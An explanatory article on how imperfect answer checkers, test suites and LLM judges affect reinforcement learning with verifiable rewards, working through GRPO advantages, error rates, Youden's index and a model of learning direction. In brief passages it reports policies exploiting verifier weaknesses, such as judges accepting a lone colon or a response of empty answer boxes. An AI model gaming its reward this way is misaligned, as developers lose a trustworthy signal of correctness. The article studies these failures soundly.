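# When is a verifier reliable enough to train on? Youden's index, flakiness and calibration

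## What is a verifier, and how does its verdict become a learning signal?

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an AI system's response to a task is correct. Developers use verifiers both to score models on benchmarks and to train them. On a benchmark, the verdicts are combined into a score, so a wrong verdict makes the score slightly wrong. In training, each verdict becomes a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of whatever earned the reward. A wrong verdict in training therefore affects the model's behaviour, so a verifier good enough for a benchmark may not be good enough to train on.

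*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, takes its reward from a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR keeps that method's objective but replaces the second network with a function. In *Tulu 3*, the function returned a reward of 10 for an answer it could confirm and 0 for anything else. For one set of school mathematics problems, it compared the last number in the response with the answer key. For prompts that set explicit constraints on the output, a separate function tested each kind of constraint. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, explains that RLVR is appealing because its reward takes little computation, needs no human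 annotation, and is reputed to be hard to game.

### From a prompt to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of training into four steps. First, the policy independently samples a group of responses to one prompt. Second, the verifier gives each response a reward, in the simplest case 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Third, the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than its group. Fourth, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

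A standard recipe for the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For response *i* in a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its estimate of how much reward to expect, and subtracts it from each response's reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains a value model to make that estimate. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves memory and computation by doing without it. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with different spreads of reward on a common scale. If every response in a group has the same reward, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage in such a group is also zero, so the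 group contributes no reward signal.

The algorithm updates the model token by token (a token is the word or word fragment that a language model writes at each step). For each token, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, caps the credit for moving that ratio too far in one update, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a right answer also reinforces any muddled reasoning that came before it, and rejecting a response makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in sound steps.

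*Tulu 3* used verifiers with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with scores from a learned reward model, so neither founding paper combined GRPO with verifiers. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with popularizing the combination.

### Eight responses to one problem

Suppose a problem's answer is 12,000 and, in a group of eight responses, only A and B reach it. A perfect verifier gives A and B a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A and B each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong responses each get (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in any group sum to zero, so raising one response's advantage lowers the combined advantage of the others.

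Now suppose the verifier has two faults. It rejects B, which is correct, because the answer ends with a full stop, and it accepts C, which wrongly answered 12,001, because it tolerates small relative errors. Two of the eight responses still have a reward of 1, so the mean is still 0.25 and the standard deviation still 0.433. An engineer who monitors only the average reward would not notice the faults, but B and C have swapped advantages. B now has −0.58 and C has +1.73.

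Both faults exist in real software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four common ways of checking mathematical answers. Some reject a right answer because of a trailing full stop or a line break. Another accepts every off-by-one answer once the reference answer reaches 10,000, because it allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand.

Errors need not come in matched pairs, and a lone error disturbs the whole group:

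| Accepted responses | Mean reward | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (no error) | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| A and C (one error each way) | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| A only (B wrongly rejected) | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| A, B and C (C wrongly accepted) | 0.375 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| None (A and B wrongly rejected) | 0 | none | 0 |

If the verifier's only mistake is rejecting B, A gets a stronger push than it would have without the error, because success looks rarer, and B loses probability alongside the wrong answers. If its only mistake is accepting C, A and B each get a weaker push, and C gets the same push as they do. If it rejects both correct responses, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. On hard problems, where a group may contain only one correct response, a single wrong rejection is enough to cause this.

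### Four outcomes and their rates

A response is either correct or incorrect, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, which leaves four possible outcomes. Accepting a correct response is a true positive and rejecting an incorrect one is a true negative. Accepting an incorrect response is a false positive; rejecting a correct one is a false negative. Three rates summarize how often these happen:

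- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Other names for it are sensitivity and recall.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, which is 1 − TPR.

In the swapped example, the verifier accepted one of two correct responses and one of six incorrect ones, so its TPR in that group is 0.5, its FNR is 0.5 and its FPR is about 0.17. A single group is far too small to estimate these rates reliably. Some papers report the true negative rate, 1 − FPR, and many report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Unlike these rates, precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If the verifier's error rates stay fixed, its precision is low when the policy is usually wrong and rises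 as the policy improves.

Reporting two rates instead of one overall accuracy figure separates two errors that do different damage. False positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalize correct behaviour, according to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) models the verifier as a noisy channel that flips a true reward of 0 to 1 with one probability and 1 to 0 with another.

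Real checkers can also crash or time out and return no verdict. Xin counts these cases separately, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have a false positive rate of zero. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of zero, it treats the crash as a rejection, so a correct response that crashes the checker becomes a false negative.

### What fixes "correct"

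All of these rates compare the verifier's verdict with a reference label, the best available judgement of whether the response is correct. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which evaluates test suites as classifiers of programs, takes its labels from trusted test cases or from the online platforms that judge programming contests. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o label mathematical answers after finding that it agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples.

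A reference can itself be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers tried to build a set of wrong labels from model answers that had been marked wrong. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. An audit that uses the same faulty key as the verifier cannot find this kind of error, since the two will agree.

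Perhaps more often, the reference is too narrow. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of real software bugs in which a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so valid fixes that use another name fail. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs but the description mentions only one. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and faulty tasks are overrepresented among those. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended instead, has similar problems. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that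 about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI has since withdrawn its endorsement.

The correct label depends on what the developer wants. A lucky guess that the verifier accepts is a true positive if only the final answer counts, but a false positive if the reasoning must also be valid. The verifier's error rates can therefore change even when the verifier stays the same. *The Verification Horizon* goes further and argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent, which people often can't spell out until a counterexample shows where the verifier departs from it. Someone still has to settle on a label, because error rates are defined only relative to one.

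### Kinds of verifier and how they err

Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, tidy its format and compare it with a reference by matching text, comparing numbers within a tolerance or using symbolic algebra. They mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that almost every mathematics answer these checkers accept is correct, but that they reject a noticeable share of correct answers in unexpected forms, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". These rejections became more common with stronger models and more varied questions. Xin traced most failures of one popular configuration to whitespace and punctuation rather than to the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. The audit used rewritten reference answers instead of real model outputs, so it identifies weak points but doesn't measure how often they would cause errors in training.

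Test suites run a program on chosen inputs and check what it does. They usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because a finite set of tests leaves some behaviour unchecked. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which generates tests for training, uses the true positive rate to judge whether the tests are correct, and the true negative rate mainly to judge how much they cover. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, judges its tests by both rates instead of the older practice of counting them, on the grounds that many random inputs can still miss special cases.

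An LLM judge is a language model that receives the response, usually with a reference answer, and writes a verdict. It can recognize that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, which many rule-based checkers miss. But LLM judges are biased towards accepting responses. Gupta and Joshi report that when model-based verifiers disagree about a response, it is usually incorrect, which suggests that the verifier that accepted it is usually wrong. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon, and a policy can learn to exploit this weakness.

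Scoring models return a number instead of a verdict. A training algorithm can use the number directly as the reward, but false positives and false negatives are defined only once someone sets a threshold for acceptance. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct and more incorrect responses, so whether a model errs mainly by accepting wrong responses or by rejecting correct ones depends partly on the threshold. Contrary to the pattern for judges, one reward model in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM, rarely accepts a wrong response and rejects many correct ones. However, the wrong responses in that test were synthetic corruptions, which may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

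These tendencies are rules of thumb. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on its family. A check produces false negatives when it requires more than correctness, such as matching the format of an answer key. It produces false positives when it requires less, such as passing twenty tests. A formal proof checker can work perfectly and still accept the wrong thing, because it checks only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement captures the original problem.

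Who builds a verifier matters because different builders leave different gaps between what it checks and what the task requires. Maintainers write tests around their own fix, which is how `get_annotation` became compulsory. Language models tend to write tests that are too strict, which shifts the errors from wrong acceptances towards wrong rejections. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the false positive rate on one hard problem from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. The researchers judged this acceptable because the original tests had left many subtleties of the problem unchecked. On other problems the generated tests were simply harmful, because they ran verified-correct code on inputs outside the specification, or on inputs that took so long to process that most correct solutions timed out.

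A verifier has a high Youden's index if it accepts correct responses much more often than incorrect ones. It has low flakiness if it returns the same verdict each time it runs on the same response. It is well calibrated if its scores match how often responses are correct, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct.

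## What does Youden's index measure?

Youden's index, usually written J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

J = TPR − FPR

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones, its J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Since TPR is 1 − FNR, J also equals 1 − FNR − FPR, and papers on noisy rewards tend to use that form, often without naming Youden. When acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, J is the average reward of a correct response minus the average reward of an incorrect one.

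J therefore determines how much of a policy's improvement shows up in the measured reward. If a share *p* of the policy's responses are correct, the verifier accepts a share FPR + J × *p* of all responses. With the rates above, when a policy improves from 30% to 40% correct, its average reward rises from 0.34 to 0.42, so a ten-point improvement is measured as eight points.

The index, J, ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the verifier makes no errors. At 0, it accepts correct and incorrect responses at the same rate, so its verdict carries no information about correctness. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0. Below 0, the verifier accepts incorrect responses at a higher rate than correct ones. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* points out, a developer who discovers this from a labelled sample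 can reverse every verdict, which turns J into −J. Reversal doesn't help when J is 0, because J stays at 0. The sign of J also determines the direction of learning, as the next section explains.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published the formula in *Science* in 1884 as a measure of how well predictions succeed. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. In that setting, TPR is the share of sick people a test detects, and FPR is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Meteorologists call it the Peirce skill score or the true skill statistic, and some machine learning papers call it informedness.

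### The ROC curve and the choice of a cut-off

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. A verifier that only accepts or rejects is a single point on this graph, and a perfect one sits in the top left corner. A verifier that ignores the response and accepts with probability *q* has a TPR and an FPR that both equal *q*, so all such verifiers lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. J is the height of a verifier's point above that diagonal.

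A scoring model traces a curve, because each acceptance cut-off gives a different pair of rates. A very high cut-off accepts nothing and puts the point at the bottom left. Lowering it moves the point up and to the right. A common rule is to choose the cut-off with the largest J, where the curve is highest above the diagonal. On a smooth curve the slope there is 1, and lowering the cut-off further would add more to FPR than to TPR. A developer who chooses a cut-off this way should measure J again on fresh responses, because the largest J in any one sample is partly luck.

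Here is an invented scoring model at four cut-offs. The last two columns apply when the two kinds of error have different weights.

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | J | TPR − 4 × FPR | TPR − 20 × FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.36 | **0.20** |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | **0.50** | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0.25 | −2.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.65 | −7.05 |

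The largest J is at a cut-off of 0.5. Whether that is the best choice depends on what the errors cost. If a wrong rejection costs *c*_FN, a wrong acceptance costs *c*_FP and a share *p* of responses are correct, the expected cost per response is:

*p* × *c*_FN × (1 − TPR) + (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP × FPR

Expected loss is lowest at the cut-off that maximizes TPR − λ × FPR, where λ = (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP / (*p* × *c*_FN). Maximizing J is the special case where λ is 1. If a fifth of responses are correct and the two errors are equally bad, λ is 4 and the best of the four cut-offs is 0.7. If a wrong acceptance is instead five times as bad as a wrong rejection, λ is 20 and the best is 0.9.

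J gives the two error rates equal weight, but this gives individual errors equal weight only when half of the responses are correct. When 5% are correct, a developer who maximizes J in effect treats one wrong rejection as being as bad as 19 wrong acceptances. That may be reasonable, since correct responses are scarce on hard problems, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

### Accuracy, precision and the Matthews correlation

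Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be high even for a useless verifier when one kind of response is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses to hard problems are correct. A verifier that rejects everything has an accuracy of 95% but a J of 0. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 accepts 45 of the correct responses and 95 of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 90%, even though its verdicts help distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones and the first verifier's do not.

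An accuracy of 95% on such a set is compatible with any J from 0 to about 0.95, depending on how the errors divide between the two kinds. Accuracy narrows the range of possible J values much more when the labels are close to balanced. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 expert-labeled responses to difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and 45% of the responses were correct. The specialized verifier xVerify-9B-C had an overall accuracy of 89.07%. Its J would be 0.76 if all of its errors were wrong rejections and 0.80 if all were wrong acceptances, so the true value must lie between these figures.

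Precision can be low even when J is high. The second verifier in the example above accepts 140 responses, of which 45 are correct, so its precision is 32% despite its J of 0.8. In the table below, that verifier's two error rates stay fixed and only the policy changes.

| Share of responses correct | J | Accuracy | Precision | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
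| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

(Accuracy stays constant here only because the verifier has the same error rate on correct and incorrect responses.)

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdict and correctness when each is coded as 0 or 1. Like J, it is 0 for uninformative verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. Its square is J times the difference between the share of accepted responses that are correct and the share of rejected responses that are correct. In the first row, these shares are 32.1% and 0.6%, a difference of 0.316, so the correlation is √(0.8 × 0.316), or 0.50. The correlation falls when correct or incorrect responses are rare, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. It is therefore a reasonable summary of one verifier on one set of responses, but a poor way to compare verifiers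 tested on different policies.

Precision matters most when a developer keeps only the accepted responses as training examples, as in fine-tuning on a model's own filtered outputs, because the model learns to imitate whatever passed. With a precision of 32%, about two thirds of those examples are wrong, even if J is high. GRPO also uses the rejected responses, so J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, matters more directly.

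Precision depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, while J is their difference. The odds that an accepted response is correct equal the odds before verification multiplied by TPR / FPR. For the verifier above, the ratio is 9, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19. The invented scoring model at a cut-off of 0.9 has a J of only 0.39, but its ratio is 40, so its precision on the same responses would be 68%. A developer who wants clean training examples should prefer the scoring model, even though it discards more than half of the correct responses.

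Gupta and Joshi's survey describes one paper that tells practitioners to put precision first and another that tells them to maximize J instead of precision alone, and it lists this disagreement as unresolved. The right choice probably depends partly on how the developer uses the verdicts. In one study in the survey, a model used the majority vote among its own answers as the answer key, and a verifier with a precision of 25% to 39% checked the votes. Using the verdicts to weight the votes beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to filter votes did harm. Theory also suggests that when a verifier picks from many sampled responses, the accuracy it can reach depends on the ROC curve near zero false positives. The cut-off with the largest J may be far from that part of the curve.

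### The index for real verifiers

J is simple to calculate from published error rates if those rates have the right denominators. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule checker, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for an LLM verifier. These rates don't have the denominators J requires, so subtracting them from 1 gives 0.90 for the rule checker and 0.50 for the LLM verifier, but not J for either.

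*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports errors as shares of all 500 responses. The rule checker wrongly rejected 52 responses, and the LLM verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Subtracting a verifier's total error share from one gives its accuracy, but calculating J requires dividing the wrong rejections by the number of correct responses and the wrong acceptances by the number of incorrect ones.

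The paper does not give the number of correct responses, but the error counts limit it. Since the LLM verifier accepted 168 incorrect responses, at most 332 were correct. The rule checker's TPR was therefore at most 1 − 52/332, or 0.84, and with no false positives its J was at most 0.84 too. If *C* responses were correct, the LLM verifier's J was:

J = 1 − 81/*C* − 168/(500 − *C*)

This is at most 0.04, when *C* is about 205, so the LLM verifier was close to useless on these responses, or worse, however many were correct. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that wrote the responses scores 52% on the same benchmark elsewhere in the paper, which suggests that roughly 260 were correct. If so, J was 0.80 for the rule checker and −0.01 for the LLM verifier.

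| Verifier | Responses judged | J |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | about 0.80, at most 0.84 |
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 | about −0.01, at most 0.04 |
| TinyV | Responses that a rule checker had rejected | 0.90 |
| xVerify-9B-C | VerifyBench | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Set with synthetic wrong responses | 0.59 |
| 18 rubric judges | Harder half of disputed rubric items | 0.11 to 0.70 |

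TinyV is a small language model that rechecks responses a rule checker has rejected. The same paper found that TinyV accepted 93% of the correct responses in that group and 3% of the incorrect ones. Its J of 0.90 is a good result for that job, but it does not show how well TinyV would work as the only verifier, because the test excluded wrong responses that a rule checker accepts.

Gupta and Joshi give an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2% for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, so its J is 0.59. The rates come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which estimates the error rates of off-the-shelf reward models from held-out data. The wrong responses were synthetic, so its J could well be lower on a real policy's mistakes.

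The rubric judges are language models that decide whether a response meets one item on a list of criteria. In the survey, their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a balanced accuracy of 55.65% corresponds to a J of only 0.11.

A low TPR can be enough to rule a verifier out, because FPR cannot be negative and so J can never exceed TPR. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Their J on science questions is therefore at most 0.35 to 0.58.

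### Different verifiers with the same index

J depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so it doesn't show the balance between them. AceMath-7B-RM has a J of 0.59, and so would a lenient judge that accepted 99% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones. Li and colleagues found milder versions of this contrast. Specialized verifiers tended to reject correct answers in unusual forms, while general-purpose language models were more likely to accept wrong answers. Anyone who reports J should also report both error rates.

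J also gives every false positive the same weight. One MATH-500 problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The model miscopied the sum and then wrote a long run of empty answer boxes, and the LLM verifier gave the response a full score. This error raises the FPR as much as accepting an answer that is off by one. But a policy can print empty boxes in response to any problem, so it could learn to do so everywhere.

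J also doesn't measure whether errors cluster. Suppose one verifier rejects a random tenth of all correct responses, while another rejects every correct response to a tenth of the prompts and none elsewhere. Both have a TPR of 0.9, but the first weakens the training signal a little on most prompts, while the second removes it completely on some. Real errors seem to cluster. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one study of groups of eight responses, the correlation between checker failures within a group was 0.53, though some of that may reflect how hard each prompt was.

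An average can also hide large differences between kinds of response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* simulated a verifier to test a method of correcting for errors. The verifier's FPR was 0.2 for all answers, but its FNR was 0.05 for answers in ordinary formats and 0.45 for answers in riskier ones. Its J was therefore 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for riskier ones, and its overall J depended on how often the policy used each format.

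The same thing happens outside simulations when problems get harder or the policy gets stronger. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, working without an answer key, that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. As the model writing the responses became stronger, the share of incorrect responses that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. J can't exceed that share, so it was at most 0.17 by the end. J is independent of how many responses are correct only while the two error rates stay constant, so a value measured on one model's responses may not apply to another's.

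A verifier that always rejects the same tenth of correct responses has the same expected TPR as one that rejects each correct response with probability 0.1 on each run. Only the second is flaky, which repeated runs over a test set can show but a single pass cannot.

J depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. At a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count equally as acceptances. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them preserves their order, so the ROC curve and the largest J stay the same, but a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25. If the training algorithm uses the score as the reward, squaring changes the reward for almost every response.

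## Why does the sign of Youden's index set the direction of learning?

When J is positive, a correct response earns more reward on average than an incorrect one. GRPO makes responses more likely if they earn more than their group's average, so over many groups it should shift probability towards correct responses. When J is negative, incorrect responses earn more on average, so GRPO should shift probability towards them instead. In a 2026 ICML paper, Rad and colleagues turned this argument into an equation for how quickly the policy's error rate on a single prompt changes.

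### From verdicts to an equation

Let *p* be the probability that the policy's response to a prompt is incorrect. (In the formulas above, *p* stood for the share of correct responses. Here it has the opposite meaning, to match Rad and colleagues' notation.) The mean reward *q* is the share of responses that the verifier accepts:

*q* = (1 − *p*) × TPR + *p* × FPR = TPR − J*p*

Each reward is either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). The derivation uses *q* and σ in place of a group's own mean and standard deviation, which is accurate when groups are large.

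A correct response has an average reward of TPR, so its expected advantage in GRPO is (TPR − *q*)/σ, which simplifies to J*p*/σ. An incorrect response has an average reward of FPR and an expected advantage of −J(1 − *p*)/σ. The gap between the two is:

J*p*/σ + J(1 − *p*)/σ = J/σ

Since σ is positive, the gap has the same sign as J.

In the earlier case, two of eight responses are correct, so *p* is 0.75. A perfect verifier gives correct responses an advantage of +1.73 and incorrect ones −0.58, a gap of 2.31. If the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.3 and σ is 0.458. The expected advantages become +1.31 and −0.44, and the gap shrinks to 1.75.

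The remaining step is to convert this gap into a change in *p*. A language model computes unbounded scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. With only two outcomes, one logit *z* is enough: *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For each sampled response, the update changes *z* by the step size η, times the advantage, times the rate at which *z* raises the logarithm of that response's probability. That rate is 1 − *p* for an incorrect response and −*p* for a correct one. Weighting each outcome by how often it occurs gives the expected change in *z*:

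η × [*p* × (−J(1 − *p*)/σ) × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × (J*p*/σ) × (−*p*)] = −η(J/σ)*p*(1 − *p*)

A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Multiplying by this factor gives Rad and colleagues' equation, in which *t* counts updates:

d*p*/d*t* = −η(J/σ)*p*²(1 − *p*)²

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) therefore appears twice. The first arises because the algorithm learns by comparing correct responses with incorrect ones, and has little to compare when either kind is rare. The second arises because changing a logit has little effect on a probability already close to 0 or 1.

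In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that GRPO's average update raises the probability that a response is labelled correct, by climbing an increasing function close to the arcsine of that probability's square root. They did not model verifier errors, but if errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the probability of acceptance is TPR − J*p*, where *p* is the probability that a response is wrong. Raising the probability of acceptance then means lowering *p* when J is positive and raising *p* when J is negative. Davis and Recht found that two simpler methods also climb increasing functions of the same probability, namely REINFORCE, which weights each response by its raw reward, and repeated fine-tuning on accepted responses. The sign of J should therefore set the direction for those methods too, although their speeds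 differ.

### Learning, drift and collapse

When J is positive, *p* falls whenever it is between 0 and 1, and the policy approaches perfect accuracy on the prompt. Rad and colleagues summarize the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", because the equation has no resting point between those values and a noisy verifier therefore leads to the same endpoint as a perfect one, only at a different speed.

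This holds even when most of the rewarded responses are wrong. In the earlier example where 5% of responses are correct, the verifier has a J of 0.8, but only 32% of the responses it accepts are correct. An accepted response has an advantage of +2.48 and a rejected one −0.40. Most incorrect responses are rejected, so their average advantage is −0.12, while the average for correct responses is +2.19. Some incorrect responses gain probability in individual groups, but over many groups incorrect responses lose probability overall. A test suite that accepts many faulty programs can still have a positive J if it accepts a larger share of working ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) predicts from the theory that training should not amplify the errors such a suite lets through.

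When J is 0, the expected change is zero at every value of *p*. But rewards still vary within each group, so the algorithm reinforces some responses and penalizes others at random. Rad and colleagues compare the result to genetic drift, in which a trait becomes more or less common by chance. Accuracy may rise in one run and fall in another, and more training will not give it a consistent direction.

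When J is negative, *p* rises towards 1 and accuracy falls towards zero, but the average reward still rises. For example, if TPR is 0.4 and FPR is 0.6, a policy that is correct half the time has an average reward of 0.5. As its accuracy falls to zero, its average reward rises to 0.6. In the equation, the average reward rises whenever J is not zero, whether accuracy is rising or falling. A rising reward curve is therefore not evidence that J is positive, and a developer needs an independent check of correctness.

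Most prompts allow several correct approaches and many kinds of mistake. Rad and colleagues call these reasoning modes and extend the equation to any number of them. The extension multiplies the rate of change by a positive factor, so it affects the speed of learning but not its direction. The factor is larger when the policy concentrates on a few modes. The extended equation also predicts that if J is positive, the most common correct approach gradually displaces the other correct ones, while the shrinking share of incorrect responses spreads evenly over different mistakes. If J is negative, the pattern reverses and the policy settles on a single mistake, usually the one most common at the start.

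### Why two verifiers with the same J teach at different speeds

The size of J affects the speed of learning, but so does σ, which depends on the mix of errors and on how often the policy is wrong. A perfect verifier has a J of 1 and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the noisy rate of change by the perfect one gives the relative speed:

relative speed = J√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / σ

The table applies this formula to three verifiers with a J of 0.5. The first makes only false positives (TPR 1, FPR 0.5), the second only false negatives (TPR 0.5, FPR 0) and the third makes both at equal rates (TPR 0.75, FPR 0.25). The table's figures aren't in Rad and colleagues' paper but follow directly from its equation.

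| Responses incorrect (*p*) | Only false positives | Only false negatives | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At *p* = 0.9, a perfect verifier accepts 10% of responses, so σ is 0.3. The verifier with only false positives accepts 55%, which raises σ to 0.50. GRPO divides by σ, so every advantage shrinks and relative speed falls to 0.5 × 0.3/0.50, or 0.30. The verifier with only false negatives accepts 5%, which lowers σ to 0.22. This enlarges the advantages and makes up for part of the lost signal, so relative speed is 0.69. At *p* = 0.1, the verifier with only false negatives is the slower one, because most responses are correct and wrong rejections increase σ.

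False positives therefore do more harm on hard prompts, and false negatives do more harm on prompts that the policy has nearly mastered. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, σ shrinks as the policy improves, and the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*². If it rejects some correct responses, σ levels off and the error eventually falls only in proportion to 1/*t*. Late in training, cutting the remaining error to a hundredth requires increasing the total number of updates about tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

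Rad and colleagues also give a simpler rule, that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. Their formula gives the ratio of noisy to perfect learning speed as proportional to 1/J, which must be a slip, since a lower J would then mean faster learning. Even with the ratio corrected to J, the rule leaves out σ. At *p* = 0.9 and a J of 0.5, training actually takes 3.3 times as many steps if all errors are false positives and 1.5 times as many if all are false negatives.

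Averaged over a long run, though, the rule can be quite good. Integrating the equation from 10% to 90% correct gives a factor of 1.97 for both of these verifiers, because each is slow where the other is fast, and 2.4 for the verifier with mixed errors. The rule is much worse on hard prompts. Going from 1% to 50% correct takes 5.5 times as many updates as with a perfect verifier if all errors are false positives, but only 1.5 times as many if all are false negatives.

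### Without the standard deviation

Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation. The expected advantages are then J*p* and −J(1 − *p*), the gap is exactly J, and the equation becomes:

d*p*/d*t* = −ηJ*p*²(1 − *p*)²

Relative speed is now J at every value of *p*, whichever kind of error the verifier makes, so a J of 0.5 exactly doubles the number of steps. Gupta and Joshi also note that scaling by J is exact for advantages that only subtract the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

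That doesn't make the simpler version faster. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens updates on prompts where the reward rarely varies. With a perfect verifier and *p* = 0.99, σ is about 0.1, so the division makes the update ten times larger. The verifier whose only errors are false positives accepts about half of all responses to such a prompt, so σ is 0.5 and the division only doubles the update. This smaller boost accounts for most of the loss on hard prompts in the table.

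### What small groups change

Real groups often contain only eight or sixteen responses, so their means and standard deviations differ from the values in the derivation. The sign of J still sets the direction of the average update. Davis and Recht's formula for groups of any size shows that this update is the gradient of the acceptance probability multiplied by a positive number.

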